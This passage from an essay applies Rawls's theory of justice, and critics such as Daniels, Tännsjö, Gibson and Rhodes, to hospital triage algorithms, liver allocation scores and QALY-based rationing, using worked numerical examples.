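None of these laws requires maximin or specifies whether a car should slow or swerve in the five-person crash. The German ban could conflict with Leben's algorithm, which estimates each person's risk partly from age and size and so might spare a frail old man because of a personal characteristic. A court would have to decide whether that counts as weighing lives or only as predicting injuries.

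## Triage algorithms and justice within hospitals

Hospitals fit Rawls's theory better than cars do in one respect, because a hospital is an institution. It can publish its rules, and in many countries people fund it together through taxes or insurance long before they need it. But an intensive care bed goes to one patient, and another may die for lack of it. *Understanding Triage* defines triage as a human decision about how to allocate life-saving resources, and treats "macro-allocation", roughly how much a society spends on what, as a different kind of decision. Triage software adds a level between these two decisions, an installed rule that applies to many patients.

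### How a triage score works

A typical triage score turns a patient's measurements into a predicted chance of survival, and the hospital then uses the predictions to rank patients. The formula below has invented weights, but many real scores have this form:

s = 6 − 0.06 × age − number of failing organs

chance of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line converts s, which can be any number, into a figure between 0 and 1. Developers choose the weights that best match the records of past intensive care patients. A similar formula, fitted to patients who stayed on ordinary wards, can estimate the chance of survival without intensive care. Suppose Maria and Joseph both need the last intensive care bed.

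| Patient | Age | Failing organs | s | Chance with the bed | Chance without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 70 | 1 | 0.8 | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| Joseph | 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 65% | 5% | 60 points |

If the software ranks patients by their chance of survival with the bed, Maria comes first. If it ranks them by how much the bed would improve their chance, Joseph comes first by a wide margin. He also comes first if the hospital treats the sickest patient first. Applying maximin to survival chances favours him too, because the lower of the two patients' chances is 50 per cent if he gets the bed and 5 per cent if Maria does. The predictions are the same under every rule, so somebody has to choose the rule on other grounds.

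Now suppose that Joseph is so ill that the bed would raise his chance of survival only from 5 to 10 per cent. Under maximin he still gets it, because the worse-off patient then has a 10 per cent chance instead of 5. A hospital that ranks patients by gain would give the bed to Maria and could expect 0.74 survivors from the pair instead of 0.60. Harsanyi made the same objection to maximin with his antibiotic example, and a programmer writing a triage rule would have to deal with it.

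A prediction also treats each patient as a member of a group. The *Israeli Position Paper*, guidance on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, told hospitals to save as many people as possible, but to judge each patient by specific medical data, not the general characteristics of groups. The formula above lowers Maria's score because other people her age have died more often, even if she is unusually fit. Any score based on past patients judges people by their group in a similar way, so a hospital that follows the Israeli guidance must decide which measurements count as facts about Maria herself.

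### A liver and its threshold

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the United Kingdom, began using an algorithm to choose which patient to offer a donated liver, and it was still doing so in 2025. Except in the most urgent cases, the algorithm calculates a "transplant benefit score" for patients on the waiting list. The score is the time a patient can expect to live over the next five years with this liver, minus the time they can expect to live over the same period without it. A patient expected to live for 4.4 of those years with the liver and 2 without it scores 2.4 years. A patient expected to live for 4 years with it and half a year without it scores 3.5 years and gets the offer first.

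Patients must also qualify for the list. An adult with chronic liver disease normally needs a severity score of at least 49 on a British scale and a better than even chance of surviving five years after the operation. NHS Blood and Transplant sets these thresholds with advice from a group of specialists and patient representatives. Doctors at each transplant centre apply them, and a surgeon can decline a particular liver on a patient's behalf.

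The severity threshold excludes people who are not ill enough, and the survival threshold excludes some who are too ill. Maximin could not justify the survival threshold, because the people it excludes are among the worst off. The benefit score is closer to the equal-chance rule, because a party who might be anyone on the list would want the liver to go where it adds the most life. But the score counts only five years of survival, and that party would presumably care about later years too. A 30-year-old who could live another forty years with a new liver gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who could live another five. Specialists chose the five-year limit, and the patients' blood tests did not require it.

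### Three choices at different levels

A hospital patient's chances depend on a national budget, a triage rule and a ranking, and the people who decide on each of these have different information.

| Choice | Who makes it | What they know | Nearest place in Rawls's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on intensive care or transplants | A legislature or health ministry | How many people fall ill, and from which social classes | Legislation under fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle |
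| The rule for ranking patients | A hospital or national medical body | What kinds of patient will come, but not who | Local justice, within limits set by the basic structure |
| One ranking | Software, with a nurse or doctor | The measurements of the patients waiting | The last stage, where people apply rules to cases |

The middle row is the hardest to place. *Emergency department triage* describes triage schemes as systematically allocating the benefits of care and the burdens of delay among sick or injured people. A single hospital's scheme looks like the internal policy of an association. A national scheme for allocating livers is harder to see that way, because a patient who dislikes it can hardly join another. Gibson (2021) thinks it unclear whether health-care institutions belong to the basic structure, because Rawls's readers disagree about where its boundary lies.

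Gibson adds that even if original-position reasoning applies to hospitals, a gap remains between judging institutions and deciding who gets what. Norman Daniels's work shows that this gap can be wide.

### Daniels on opportunity and procedure

Rawls had left serious illness out of his theory, and Daniels, an American philosopher, extended the theory to cover it in *Just Health Care* (1985). He based his argument on fair equality of opportunity, the part of Rawls's second principle that requires people with similar talents and motivation to have similar chances in life. A child with untreated hearing loss may fall behind at school and never compete for jobs she could have done well. Disease and disability narrow the range of lives open to people, so a society that cares about fair opportunity has to provide health care, much as it has to provide schools.

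Like Rawls's theory, this argument applies to institutions. It gives people a claim to a health system that protects their opportunities, and Rawls came close to adopting it in *Justice as Fairness*, where he treated medical care as one of the things people need for fair equality of opportunity. It also protects health care more strongly than the difference principle could, because fair opportunity has priority over raising incomes. As Gibson points out, efficiency is not the first consideration in distributing such a good.

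The argument is much less useful for ranking patients. Suppose a health ministry can treat either 100 people with a very severe illness, who would improve slightly, or 1,000 people with a moderate one, who would recover completely. Both groups have less than their fair range of opportunity. Someone who wants to help those with the least opportunity would choose the 100, while someone who wants to restore the most opportunity would choose the 1,000. Choosing between Maria and Joseph is even harder, because whoever dies loses every opportunity.

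By the 1990s, Daniels had concluded that his principle could not settle how much priority the sickest should have, or when small benefits to many outweigh a large benefit to a few. He thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing about these questions. In a 1997 article on the limits that insurers place on care, he and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, argued that a fair procedure could make such limits legitimate. Under their procedure, the people who set limits must publish their reasons, and fair-minded people would have to accept those reasons as relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, and somebody must enforce these conditions.

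A hospital could already apply this test to triage software. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the hospital can't publish its reasons. If a patient's family has no way to show that the software recorded the wrong number of failing organs, they have no real appeal. But a committee might follow every step of the test and still adopt a rule that refuses intensive care to everyone over 60. Fair-minded people could object that age alone is irrelevant, but they would be relying on a moral view about age that the test doesn't provide.

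Even so, Daniels's change of mind is good evidence of how far Rawls's principles reach. Few people wanted to extend them to medicine more than he did, yet he turned to a procedure for choosing among patients.

### Who counts as the worst off

Articles on triage often include a principle of priority to the worst off, which *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* explains as "sickest first". Rawls's difference principle also favors the worst off, but his "least advantaged" are a social class, identified by their lifetime prospects of primary goods such as income. Rawls called health a natural good, which institutions influence but do not directly control.

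Suppose a wealthy barrister with a failing heart and a cleaner with a broken wrist arrive at the same hospital. The barrister is the sicker patient, while the cleaner belongs to the least advantaged class. Any sensible doctor would treat the barrister first. This doesn't violate the difference principle, which doesn't tell doctors whom to treat. The principle does bear on whether people like the cleaner can afford to see a doctor, and on why they so often arrive sicker.

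"Sickest first" therefore needs a different foundation. *Measuring need, not ranking suffering* (Holm Bodin, 2025) reports a proposal by the ethicist Niklas Juth and his co-authors to base priority for severe illness on prioritarianism, the view that the worse off someone is, the stronger the reasons to help them. On this view, severity depends on how much the illness burdens the patient's own health and quality of life, so a doctor does not need to know how anyone else is faring. Other reasons can outweigh even strong reasons to help the worse off, so a prioritarian, unlike someone who followed maximin, could give Maria the bed when the bed would raise Joseph's chance by only five points.

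### Tännsjö and Gibson on absolute priority

In a 2019 book, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö applied three theories to the treatment of patients, all of which he considered defensible: utilitarianism, egalitarianism and what he called the maximin/leximin theory. The last is the view that people should give absolute priority to making the worst-off individual as happy as possible. He argued that under all three theories, health services should spend less on slightly extending the lives of dying patients and more on treating mental illness.

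Tännsjö acknowledged that Rawls would not apply his own theory to individual cases, but he thought that anyone who took Rawls's reasons seriously should. The main reason, as he understood it, is that people lead separate lives, so a larger gain to one person cannot make up for another's loss.

Gibson replied that the separateness of persons is indeed one of Rawls's ideas, but that it does not lead to maximin or leximin without further assumptions. In the triage case, whichever of Joseph and Maria gets the bed, that patient's gain does not compensate the other for losing it. The separateness of persons therefore counts against both choices equally, and putting the worse-off patient first requires some further principle.

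On Gibson's reading, the difference principle rests on reciprocity. People produce the benefits of social life together, so everyone has an initial claim to a share. A person who does better than others, partly through luck, has to be able to justify this to those who have less. He can do so if his advantages also improve their prospects. Joseph could not justify getting the bed to Maria in this way, since it does nothing for her. Reciprocity fits the funding of a health service much better, because taxpayers and staff produce the service together.

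In *Setting Health-Care Priorities* (2021), a reply to critics with the same title as his book, Tännsjö accepted that the separateness of persons does not entail his theory, noting that Nozick had drawn a very different conclusion from the same idea. But he regarded most of Gibson's points as irrelevant, because he had never claimed to interpret Rawls. He had built a complete moral theory on what he took to be Rawls's rationale, and that theory has to be judged on its merits.

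That is a fair defence of the theory, but it removes the main reason for calling a maximin triage program Rawlsian. The theory would also be very hard to implement because it concerns happiness over a whole life. By that measure, a woman of 70 who has been severely depressed for thirty years may be worse off than a man dying at 40, but triage software has her blood pressure and oxygen level and no record of her past happiness.

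In discussing a doctor who must choose between patients she is already treating and new arrivals, Tännsjö also said that people should settle the question when they establish standard practice, not at the bedside. So even someone who rejects Rawls's limit on his theory's scope can want institutions to do the moral reasoning in advance.

### Different principles in different parts of medicine

Daniels and Tännsjö both begin with general theories of justice. Rhodes (2018), in *Medicine and Contextual Justice*, argues against starting there because no single goal defines justice in medicine. She thinks several principles legitimately apply, and that their importance varies with the situation. In her view, a just allocation reflects the human interests and priorities at stake.

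An emergency department can reasonably treat the sickest first, because most of the people it keeps waiting will still get effective treatment a few hours later. A transplant team can't rely on this reasoning, because a patient passed over for a liver may never be offered another. At a routine clinic, where delay does little harm, first come, first served works well enough. A triage algorithm that suits one of these settings could do harm in another.

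This resembles Rawls's view that associations need principles suited to their own purposes. Rhodes limits her argument to medical professionals and institutions, and says that insurance and national policy are likely to involve further considerations. She keeps Rawls's idea of agreement among reasonable people who offer reasons they can justify to one another, but rejects the expectation that they will agree on one principle.

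The political theorist Robert Goodin makes a related distinction between "global" principles, such as utilitarianism, which apply to every area of life, and principles of "local justice" that apply only within health care. In his reply to Tännsjö in *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, Goodin accepts that a local principle is sometimes just a special case of a global one, but denies that it always is. One local principle is that doctors should never abandon a patient. Tännsjö objects that such principles are too vague for hard cases. This one could require only comforting a patient whom the hospital cannot treat, which everybody can accept, or it could require treating her however much that harms others, which hardly anybody can accept.

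His objection has some force against Rhodes too. A programmer who is told that several principles matter still doesn't know what to do when they conflict. But the objection is less serious if a hospital ranks the principles separately for each setting and publishes the ranking, because a designer can do that for one emergency department without a complete theory of justice.

### A rule agreed before anyone is ill

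*The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey on rationing in newborn intensive care, points out that Rawls never used the veil of ignorance to allocate health care. Other philosophers have, and they disagree about which rule people would choose behind the veil. The best-known dispute is about quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). These are years of life multiplied by a figure for their quality, so two years at half quality count the same as one year in full health.

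John Harris thought that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) put disabled people in double jeopardy, because a disability that already makes their lives harder can also deny them treatment. Suppose a wheelchair user would live another 30 years with a new heart, and a health economist rates the quality of each year at 0.7, for a gain of 21 QALYs. A patient without her disability who would live 25 years in full health would gain 25 QALYs, so a hospital that maximized QALYs would give that patient the heart.

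In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) used a veil-of-ignorance argument. They argued that self-interested people who did not know which patient they were would want to save the life of whoever had the most to gain. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of philosophy course notes from Pomona College, works through their example of Otto and Richard, who both need a heart. With it, Otto would live another 20 years and Richard another 38, both in full health. A table in the notes compares giving the heart to Richard with tossing a coin.

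| Rule | Otto's expected years | Richard's expected years | Expected years for someone equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Coin toss | 10 | 19 | 14.5 |

The equal-chance rule favours giving the heart to Richard. Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, replied that everyone has an equal interest in going on living, so people behind the veil would have no reason to prefer either patient. He also argued that allocating by QALYs leaves only half of the people eligible for survival, while a lottery leaves everyone eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues (1996), in *Another peep behind the veil*, answered that someone who is certain to be eligible for a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of survival still has only a 50 per cent chance of survival.

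That answer is correct about survival, but it weakens their case. Behind the veil, a party has the same even chance of living under both rules, so the argument for QALYs rests entirely on the extra years. Someone who cares much more about surviving than about living longer would hardly mind which rule the hospital used. Gibson notes that a party can't assume she shares any one view of what makes preferences rational, since she may turn out to be someone who would give almost anything for a few more months. She can't assume the figure of 0.7 either, because the wheelchair user may reject it.

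Maximin gives no clear answer either. The worst outcome under both rules is death, so they tie. If one compares the two men's expected years instead, maximin favors the coin toss, because it gives Otto 10 expected years rather than none.

Maximin gives a clearer answer about the budget. The Pomona notes describe a society that can pay for either kidney dialysis or hip replacements. Neglecting dialysis leads at worst to death, and neglecting hips leads at worst to life with a painful hip, so maximin favours dialysis. This choice meets two of Rawls's conditions for maximin better than a crash does, because it avoids an intolerable outcome, early death, and its own worst outcome, life with a bad hip, is tolerable. But it doesn't meet his condition about likelihoods. If one person in 2,000 will need dialysis and one in 20 will need a new hip, a person might accept the small risk of death to avoid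 the much larger risk of years in pain, just as people accept small risks of death for smaller benefits when they drive.

### What people know before they fall ill

Tännsjö has his own veil argument for giving resources to the many. He thinks people behind a veil should opt for a "maximal equal chance". Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. Five patients each need a fifth of it, and a sixth needs all of it. A coin toss gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of treatment. If the hospital always treats the five, someone who doesn't know which patient she is has a five in six chance. But under this policy the chances are equal only behind the veil, and the sixth patient has no chance once he knows who he is.

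For some illnesses, people have almost no idea who will need the drug, so agreeing on the rule before anyone falls ill seems to solve this problem without a thought experiment. But for other illnesses, people already know a good deal about who is likely to need it.

Suppose an epidemic in a town of 100,000 people will leave 400 needing intensive care, and the hospital has beds for 200. Half of the 400 would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving in a bed, and the other half, who all have chronic lung disease, would have a 30 per cent chance. Nobody survives without a bed. If the hospital fills its beds by lottery, it saves 80 people from the first group and 30 from the second, and 290 die. If it gives priority to those with better chances, 240 die. A resident who knew nothing about her own health would want the second rule.

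But the 10,000 residents with chronic lung disease know that they have it.

| Rule | Risk of death, residents with lung disease | Risk of death, other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 170 in 10,000 | 13 in 10,000 |
| Priority to better chances | 200 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

The second rule saves fifty lives overall but raises the risk for people who were already in more danger. A real vote held before the epidemic would probably pass it, though most people with lung disease would vote against it. Parties behind a veil that also hid chronic illness would agree to it if they followed the equal-chance rule. If they applied maximin to the two groups instead, they would favour the lottery. Setting a rule early therefore removes only some of the knowledge that makes people partial, and the legislators or doctors who set it have to deliberately disregard the rest.

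### Once the patients are known

When Maria and Joseph arrive, Rawls would have the doctor apply the rule without reasoning again from behind the veil of ignorance. She can still use the earlier reasoning to explain the decision to the patient who loses, provided he shared in the rule's benefit. If Joseph had been healthy, with no idea that he would fall ill, she could tell him that the rule had improved his chances throughout his life, until his organs failed. She could not honestly say this to someone who had had lung disease since childhood.

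The rule may also give a different answer from a veil of ignorance applied only to the patients present. The participants in the ventilator experiment imagined being either of two known patients. Someone reasoning this way about Maria and Joseph would give Joseph the bed, since he would gain 60 points and she would gain 19. But if Joseph would need the bed for thirty days and patients like Maria need it for five, six such patients could use it in turn and gain 114 points in total. Anyone agreeing on a rule beforehand has to count the five patients who have not yet arrived.

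Such reasoning is much harder to apply to a patient who already has a bed. Suppose Joseph is on a ventilator, his chance of survival has fallen to 20 per cent, and a newcomer would have a 70 per cent chance in his place. People who knew only these figures, and not whether they would be Joseph or the newcomer, would have a selfish reason to let the hospital move the ventilator. Many would still see a difference between failing to give Joseph a machine and taking away the one keeping him alive. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* reports that withdrawing treatment this way without the patient's consent is unlawful in several European countries.

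A doctor also needs some freedom to overrule the score. If the software has counted Maria's old kidney problem as a newly failing organ, correcting the error serves the purpose of the rule, and people who agreed to the rule would want the doctor to do it. If the doctor moves Maria up because she has grown fond of her after a night of talking, Joseph can complain that he was denied the rule that was supposed to apply to everyone. The software can't always distinguish these reasons, so the hospital should have doctors record why they overruled it and have someone else read the records.
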